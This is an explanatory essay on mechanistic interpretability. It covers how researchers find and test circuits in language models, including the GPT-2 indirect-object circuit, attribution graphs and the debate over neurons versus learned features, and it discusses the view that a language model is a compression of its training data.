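# What circuits inside language models show about how to describe their computation

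## What is a circuit, and which descriptions of language models are in dispute?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. People write the training procedure but not the computation it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work backwards from the weights to the steps of that computation. They usually explain a behaviour by describing a circuit, which is a part of the network, made up of components and the connections between them, that they claim produces the behaviour.

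Researchers have traced circuits in language models for copying patterns, recalling facts, adding numbers and choosing rhymes. It is less clear what these circuits mean for an older argument about how to describe the models. Four descriptions have serious defenders: a compressed copy of the training text, a collection of rules of thumb, a set of general algorithms, and a system that reasons, plans and believes.

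### One sentence through the network

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how a transformer recalls a fact, using the example *The Golden Gate Bridge is in*, which is likely to be followed by *San Francisco*. The explanation is idealised, and real networks are messier.

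The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. We'll assume each of the six words here is one token. The program then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). At this stage, the vector for *Bridge* is the same as it would be in a sentence about dentistry, apart from added information about position.

From here on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. The network is a stack of blocks, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Both read the stream and add something to it. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after block $\ell$,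 and $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream partway through, after the heads have made their addition, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the components added to it. This is a large part of why researchers can hope to understand a transformer by analyzing its components separately.

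Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. A head computes one vector, the query, for the current position, and two more, a key and a value, for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query (the larger their dot product), the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position's stream. At *Bridge*, for example, a head might put most of its weight on *Golden* and *Gate* and copy their content into the stream, which then carries information about one particular bridge.

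An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to a larger one, $\sigma$ suppresses the weak values, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original size. In the idealised case, $W_1$ combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one strong signal for the Golden Gate Bridge, and $W_2$ turns that signal into associated facts. Beckmann and Queloz imagine an output of 0.9 times a "San Francisco" direction, plus 1.0 times "completed in 1937", plus 0.8 times "designed by Joseph Strauss".

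All of that has happened at *Bridge*, but the prediction has to come from the last position, *in*, so a second head must copy the "San Francisco" part there. This head has to be in a later block than the MLP layer that retrieved the fact, because a head can read other positions only as earlier blocks have left them. A final multiplication then turns the stream at *in* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. *San* should be near the top. This whole run is one forward pass. To continue the text, the program appends *San* and runs the network again.

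The second run may need much less. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that part of every transformer's output comes along a direct path from the starting vector to the final scores, with no layer in between. This path can only carry statistics about word pairs, such as the fact that *Obama* often follows *Barack*. *Francisco* after *San* looks like a similar case, so the two halves of one place name could come from quite different computations.

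### Features and circuits

Calling something a "San Francisco direction" needs some justification. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, or a unit researchers have trained to represent one, that responds to a recognisable property of the input or planned output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that the feature's activity must affect what the model does, as well as predict when the property is present.

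The best-known case is again the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 that responded to the bridge in several languages and in images, and that reached its strongest values only for that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influenced the model's output and was not merely correlated with the bridge.

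Researchers describe features as directions rather than single neurons because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which causes some interference. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea that features are directions as working hypotheses, because some features seem to be curved or spread over several dimensions, and a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. They also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only place where the model represents it.

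A circuit, as defined in the survey, is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components (heads, MLP layers) or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. For the bridge sentence, the circuit would run from the tokens *Golden* and *Gate* through the first head to the MLP layer at *Bridge*, then through the second head to *in*, and finally to the score for *San*.

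Researchers use the word "circuit" for two different things. Some look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a dataset of prompts. One well-known circuit of this kind consists of 26 attention heads in seven functional groups and identifies which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. Other researchers trace the features behind a single answer to a single prompt. In both cases, the circuit is a hypothesis that researchers need to test by intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal activity during a run. A correct circuit can still be incomplete, because researchers may find one real pathway to an answer and miss others.

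### Why the training objective leaves the method open

In the first stage of training, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token given the ones before it, $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$, and an optimisation program adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Many people conclude from this that a language model only predicts tokens, or only matches patterns. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. More importantly for circuits, it wrongly treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

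The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation make the mistake easier to see. In 1982, Marr argued that explaining an information-processing system requires describing the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical material that carries them out. Two people can both multiply 7 by 8, one by remembering a times table and the other by adding eight sevens. They solve the same problem with roughly the same brain tissue, but their procedures differ. The difference shows when they are asked for 7 times 83, which repeated addition can solve but a memorized times table doesn't cover.

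In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies the scheme to language models. The first level (predict the next token) and the third (matrix multiplications on parallel hardware) are clear. The second remains poorly understood, and "pattern matching" barely describes it. Kelly compares the phrase to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain why the river runs where it does.

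Good prediction does not show that a model understands anything. Training favours whatever lowers the prediction error, and a memorised answer, a lucky shortcut and a general method lower it equally when they give the same probabilities. To find out which one a model uses, researchers have to test it on cases where the three would give different probabilities, or examine its internal computation.

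### Where the dispute came from

Decades before today's language models, Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and replies by finding one that matches the exchange so far and typing out its next line. The machine would converse sensibly with anyone, yet Block credited it with "the intelligence of a toaster". A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour already reveals that it isn't intelligent, in which case inner processes would matter less to judging intelligence than Block thought.

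Forty years later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made a related criticism of real systems in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that training text contains linguistic form without meaning, so a model that learns from it stitches sequences of words together by probability, with no communicative intent and no model of the world. Sceptics have used "stochastic parrot" as shorthand for this view ever since.

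The other famous comparison is from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) likens the chatbot to an image file that saves space by storing an approximation. On this account, ChatGPT keeps much of the information on the web but not the exact wording, and it fills the gaps with something plausible, so its false statements of fact are compression artefacts.

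None of these arguments was based on looking inside a trained network. Block's machine was imaginary, Bender and colleagues reasoned mostly from the training data, and Chiang reasoned from outputs. Millière and Buckner have since pointed out that language models are not literally Block's machine, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. More careful sceptics now say that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases that resemble their training examples and become unreliable on cases that differ more.

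### What each description predicts

The compression description treats a model as a compact encoding of regularities in its training text. Its proponents expect common patterns to survive and rare ones to blur. Kelly more specifically expects the regularities to survive but the links between a claim and the particular evidence for it to be lost. Proponents also expect a network under pressure to compress to replace stored examples with the rule that generates them. There is some evidence of this in "grokking", where a network appears only to memorise for a long time, then abruptly starts to get unseen cases right. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network's internal complexity typically falls as this happens.

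The claim that language models compress their training text is harder to refute, because in a loose sense every good predictor compresses. Chiang's version, in which the compression is blurry, is easier to test. Chiang observed that the best way to compress a million worked sums is probably to write a calculator. GPT-3, a model from 2020, got about ten per cent of five-digit problems right and seemed not to carry the 1, which Chiang took as evidence of a superficial approximation. A circuit that carried correctly on sums absent from the training text would refute Chiang's version for arithmetic, but it would not refute the general claim, since a calculator is also a very good way to compress sums.

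Someone who favours the heuristic description expects a model to contain many narrow rules of thumb whose effects add up, rather than a general procedure like a calculator's. For example, a rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun is right in many ordinary sentences, but it gives *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*, where the verb should be *are*. A model built from such rules should contain parts that each respond to a small range of inputs, with no single part on which the whole task depends, and it should fail where the rules don't apply. Millière and Buckner note that superficial changes to a task can make performance collapse, which fits this description. Success on cases that the shortcuts should get wrong counts against it. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues in which models trained only on sentences with subject and verb side by side still got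 agreement right when many words separated them. This rules out the nearest-noun rule in those models, but not every more sophisticated rule.

According to the algorithmic description, a model runs general procedures that work on any input of the right kind. If so, the model should use the same few components across very different inputs, intermediate results should sit in identifiable places, and changing an intermediate result should change the answer in the way the procedure dictates. The description is less plausible if the supposed procedure handles only some of the inputs, or if the model is accurate only on inputs like those in its training data. However, no model can run a procedure on inputs of unlimited size. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can perform, and proofs show that a transformer cannot solve some problems without changes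 to its design or the way it runs. A fair test therefore checks whether the procedure works on inputs up to the size that the network has the capacity to process. The border between algorithms and heuristics is also blurry, because a few hundred rules that together cover every case start to look like an inelegantly implemented algorithm.

According to the cognitive description, words such as concept, inference, plan and belief pick out real parts of the computation. Its supporters expect to find features that respond to the same thing whatever the wording or language, later steps that use those features, and states that stand for conclusions or words the model has not yet written. Beckmann and Queloz defend a graded version, with concepts at the bottom, facts that connect them above, and principles that unify many facts at the top. Those who accept the parrot paper's view must predict the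 opposite, that a language model has no model of the world at all, and experimenters can check that. Evidence against the cognitive description would include states that track a belief or a plan but make no difference when someone alters them, or a "belief" that comes and goes with the phrasing of the question. Even a clear positive result would not settle whether the model understands, because, as Kelly says, representing spatial relations does not automatically amount to understanding space.

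### When the descriptions conflict

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model contains many grades of mechanism, from verbatim memory and word-pair statistics to compact general circuits. For example, a model could recite a famous speech from memory and parse a new sentence by a general procedure. On this view, the useful question is which mechanisms handle a given task, and it is a mistake to ask what language models as a class "really" do.

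The descriptions can also be true of the same task at different levels. Kelly sorts the field into three accounts. The first describes models as sequence predictors but doesn't describe the structures that form inside them. The second describes circuits but lists the parts without explaining how the whole system works. The third uses near-cognitive terms but has trouble explaining why models lose competence when the surface of a problem changes. Kelly thinks a good theory of the middle level would make the three complementary, and proposes "representational compression" as its central idea.

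The same part of a network might be a compression of the sums in the training text, a method for adding and, at a finer level of detail, a set of rules about digits. But if people can move each description to another level whenever a result contradicts it, no result can count against any of them. For one task in one model, the heuristic and general-algorithm descriptions do predict different behavior on inputs unlike the training data, and different failures when an experimenter removes a part. Anyone who wants to use a circuit to decide between them has to name the task, the model and the level first.

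## How do researchers find a circuit and test it?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The simplest check is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict this property from the activity of one layer. The researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the layer's activity, trains the probe on most of the recordings and tests it on the rest. The model doesn't change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares linear probes, the simplest kind, to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the layer contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

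Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, and it produced a rich catalogue of the information present in model activations. But a model may not use the information a probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's internal activity, even though counting in twos requires no planning. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that probing is one of several methods that can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

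### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers change the component's activity and see how the output changes. The crudest change is ablation, which switches the component off. Researchers can do this by setting its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual level. Many researchers therefore prefer mean ablation, which replaces the activity with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes whatever varies across those texts and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends heavily on which texts the researcher picks.

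Ablation can show that a component matters, but not much about what information it carries. Activation patching is more specific. For example, a model should continue the sentence *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* with *Mary*.

1. Run the model on this sentence and record how strongly it prefers *Mary* to *John*.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, and save the activity of every component.
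3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activity with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the preference for *Mary* has fallen.

A large fall means that the component carried information about the names that the model needed. It doesn't show where that information went, because the change can spread through every later layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which limits the spread. The researcher overwrites a head's activity only along the direct paths from that head to a chosen receiver, which might be another head or the final scores. Other attention heads along the way don't respond to the change. Everything after the receiver then runs as usual. If the preference for *Mary* still falls, the connection between the head and the receiver matters, and the researcher can draw an edge between them.

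### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small picks the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model gives the recipient a higher score than the giver in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. On average, the recipient's score is 3.56 higher, and a gap of that size makes the recipient about 35 times as probable as the giver.

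A simple procedure solves this task: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, in seven classes, that they claim carry out this procedure. In the table below, a head "attends" to a position when it puts most of its weight there.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
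| Previous token heads | *went* | Copy information about the first *John* from the position just before |
| Duplicate token heads | second *John* | Attend to the first *John* and write its position into the stream |
| Induction heads | second *John* | Attend to *went*, the word that followed the first *John*, and write the same position and a sign that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | *to* | Attend to the second *John* and reduce the name movers' attention to *John* |
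| Name mover heads | *to* | Attend to *Mary* and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | *to* | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | *to* | Take over the copying if the name movers are out of action |

The researchers worked through the network backwards. They first patched the direct path from every head to the final scores, and found three heads that strongly favoured the right name. They hypothesised that these heads attend to a name and copy it. To test this, they passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's weights, as though the head were attending to nothing else. The same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, lowered the right name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads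 protect the model from being confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to *Mary* and not to *John*. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads, which they called S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four together, the name movers shifted attention towards the first *John*. The S-inhibition heads could be transmitting the repeated name ("avoid *John*") or its location ("avoid the fourth word"), so the researchers built sentences in which one of these signals was intact and the other inverted. Both signals had an effect, but location had a larger effect than the name.

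The researchers then traced the location signal to the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' output with output from sentences where the location signal was different lowered the preference for the right name by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Using output from sentences where a different name was repeated at the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So these early heads pass on a pointer to the repeated name, like a memory address in a program. This is good evidence for the algorithmic description of this one task, because an intermediate result has an identifiable place in the network and altering it changes the answer as the algorithm implies.

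When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads had taken over the copying. Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the rest did various things, including copying both names equally. The researchers suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing. Whatever the cause, a small effect from knocking out a component doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it.

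### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the averages from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was which and kept the grammar. Let $F(C)$ be the average gap between the two names' scores when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the gap for the full model. The circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original gap of 3.56, and the recipient was still around 22 times as probable as the giver.

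A faithful circuit can leave out a great deal. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms for the same job, either of which is enough by itself. A researcher who finds one of them will get perfect faithfulness and miss half of the explanation. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike to damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

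should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ knocked out". There are far too many sets to try them all. The circuit did well when the researchers chose sets at random or removed one class of heads at a time. They then searched deliberately for bad cases, adding one head at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible, and found sets where it reached 3.09, which is nearly as large as the full model's whole preference for the right name. The heads in these sets came from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for the combination.

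The last criterion, minimality, tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ clearly changes $F$. Every head passed, although some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original gap.

Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. It scored as well as the full circuit on faithfulness, but random knockouts quickly showed that it was incomplete. A faithfulness score alone therefore can't distinguish a careful explanation from a rough one. In the deliberate search for bad cases, though, the full circuit did about as badly as the cruder one.

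Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version of these measures that is easier to compare across tasks. If $m$ is the average score gap and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit under study ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

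where $\overline{C}$ is everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task. This completeness test needs only one ablation per prompt. It is much cheaper than a search over subsets, and it would miss the kind of failure that such a search turned up in GPT-2 small.

Another way to test a circuit is to use it to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 small finds the recipient by discarding the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as one saying that Mary had a good day, between the trip to the store and John's gift of the milk. The model then preferred the giver's name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the error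 rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

The experiment partly supports the algorithmic description and partly counts against it. The procedure depends on counting names, which is narrower than working out who gave what to whom, and it fails where counting is a poor guide. But discarding every repeated name in these passages would leave none, and the model still preferred the right one about 77 per cent of the time, so it must have been using something that the three-step procedure leaves out. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments, and they found that the model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

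### Attribution graphs

An attention head may do many unrelated jobs in different texts, and an MLP layer certainly does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wanted smaller parts, and their method has become the main alternative to studying whole heads. It relies on transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the same input $h$ and computes

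$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $\hat{y}$ should match the MLP layer's output and $f$ suppresses weak values. The vector $z$ is very long, but training penalises activity in it, so nearly all its entries are zero for any given token. Each entry is a feature. Researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose scores it raises.

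Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku. They then substituted the features for the MLP layers to make a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or where it was more than 80 per cent confident.

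The replacement disagrees with the model half the time, which makes it a weak basis for explaining the model, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the MLP layer's true output minus the transcoder's imitation. They also fix the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives each earlier position) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

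The reason for fixing so much is that the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, the edge from $s$ to a later feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ sums up all the direct routes between them, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. The attribution graph contains these edges along with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so where one of them has a strong effect, the explanation simply stops.

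In one example, the 18-layer model reads *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* and completes the acronym with *DAG*. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then group the features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, three features respond to *Digital* in different contexts, but they go into one supernode because only the initial D matters here. The finished diagram has a path from each of the three words to features for its first letter, and from there to features that promote *DAG*.

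Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. Grouping by hand takes some judgement. In another graph, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word *synergy* than to Jordan. That may be harmless for one prompt, but it means that the tidy diagrams partly reflect the choices of the people who drew them.

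The method therefore needs a check in the original model. The researchers reverse the sign of every feature in a supernode, add the resulting change to the original model's activity, and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. Suppressing the features for *Digital* or for *Analytics* weakened the features for saying *DA*, as the graph implied. Across their prompts, the results were generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. In their work on Qwen models, Hanna and Ameisen added a useful control by repeating the interventions on randomly chosen features. Boosting the features they had identified improved the model's answers, but boosting random features did not.

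Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed both in the graph and during the interventions, so neither the graph nor the test can detect a feature that works by changing where a head attends. In the acronym example, the word *National* has hardly any influence, and they suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. The method would miss much of the circuit in GPT-2 small for the same reason, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to include them in the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, mostly with ordinary single-layer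 transcoders.

### Single neurons or learned features

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several of them argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP layer. In the formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, one row of $W_1$ determines when the neuron fires, and one column of $W_2$ is the fixed vector it adds to the stream, in proportion to its activation.

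Arora and colleagues point out that learned features only approximate the model, that a single concept can be split among several of them, and that using them to follow a model through its training requires extra computation. They compared neurons with learned features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Because ablating units one at a time would take too long, they estimated each unit's effect by multiplying the change in its activity between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by the output's sensitivity to that unit. They then kept the highest-scoring units and ablated the rest in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made the neuron circuits as compact as those built from learned features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the MLP layer's output,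 after $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The argument reached a much wider audience in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view, partly through a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now attributes such cases to ordinary generalisation and to flaws in early networks and tools. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the result looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't watched the neuron develop.

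A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for part of the difference. But the 90 per cent figure also depends on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

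*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, avoids some of this vagueness by looking at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token *John* in both cases, which connects inputs that otherwise look unrelated. To interpret what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which picks out the concepts that a model is poised to put into words. The technique comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, and their output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.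 Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to read circuits neuron by neuron, but they don't show that each neuron stands for a concept in the sense the cognitive description requires. A neuron that promotes *John* has a single job, but that job covers both an evangelist and a piece of software. Learned features carry a different risk, because transcoder training rewards features that are rarely active and easy to tell apart. A graph built from them could therefore look more like a chain of separate concepts than the model's own computation does. In practice, neurons and learned features perform fairly similarly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as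 well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), measured how much of a model's neural activity can be ignored. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP networks, or experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the prediction error by 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several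 unrelated roles.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons were perfectly legible, a researcher would still have to select and group them, as with the features in an attribution graph. Other critics object to the broader claim. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center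 said it gives the public an unrealistic picture of how little researchers understand.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both camps may be right about different parts of the network. On this view, models store extra features in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons, where the resulting interference would add too much noise. Researchers could then read the MLP layers neuron by neuron, but would still need another way to separate the overlapping directions in the stream. The circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads, so reading neurons would mainly help explain the contribution of the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left unexplained.

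## In what sense is a language model a compression of its training data?

The claim that a language model is a compression of its training data is about the whole network, so its supporters mostly rely on measurements of whole networks rather than on circuits. It starts from the established mathematical result that any program for predicting text can be turned into one for compressing text without loss, and vice versa.

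### Prediction and lossless compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model, and both already have the words *The Golden Gate Bridge is in*. The sender wants to transmit the rest, *San Francisco* and a full stop, in as few bits as possible. If the model gives *San* a probability of 0.5, then *Francisco* 0.8, then the full stop 0.25, the sender can use these probabilities to encode the text with a method called arithmetic coding.

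1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. *San* gets half of it, say 0.5 to 1.
2. Divide that piece in the same way. *Francisco* gets four-fifths, say 0.5 to 0.9.
3. Divide again. The full stop gets a quarter, say 0.5 to 0.6.
4. Send the shortest string of binary digits that picks out a range inside this last piece. Here it is 1000, which stands for 0.5 to 0.5625.

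The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and reads off the token whose piece contains the number at each step. The last piece has a width of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, and a narrower piece takes more digits to pin down. In general, the length of the message in bits is

$$L(x_1 \ldots x_n) \approx -\log_2 P(x_1 \ldots x_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

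plus at most two bits for the whole text. In the example this comes to 3.3 bits, and the actual message took four. A model that had learned nothing, and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would need about 47 bits for the same three tokens.

This sum, averaged over the training text, is the prediction error that training reduces. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) therefore treats learning to model language as equivalent to learning to compress it.

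In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors and ran them on a gigabyte each of text, images and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, shrank the text, which came from Wikipedia, to 8.3 per cent of its size, while the best conventional program reached 23.0 per cent. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so its results on images and speech are more surprising. It shrank greyscale image patches to 48.0 per cent and speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a specialised image format, and 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a specialised audio format. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent.) Since Chinchilla was trained on text, it presumably picked up the regularities of each image or recording from the part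 it had already processed. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images.

These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and including it brings the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 14,000 per cent of its original size. At these rates, the sender would have to transmit roughly a terabyte of similar text before the space saved by using Chinchilla made up for the model's size.

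Delétang and colleagues also used the equivalence in the other direction, to turn a compressor into a predictor. If adding a symbol $b$ to a text $x$ makes the compressed file only slightly longer, the compressor implicitly assigns $b$ a high probability, proportional to $2^{\ell(x) - \ell(xb)}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the compressed file. They used this to complete half-finished images with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Neither gzip's completions nor Chinchilla's were coherent, but gzip's were much noisier.

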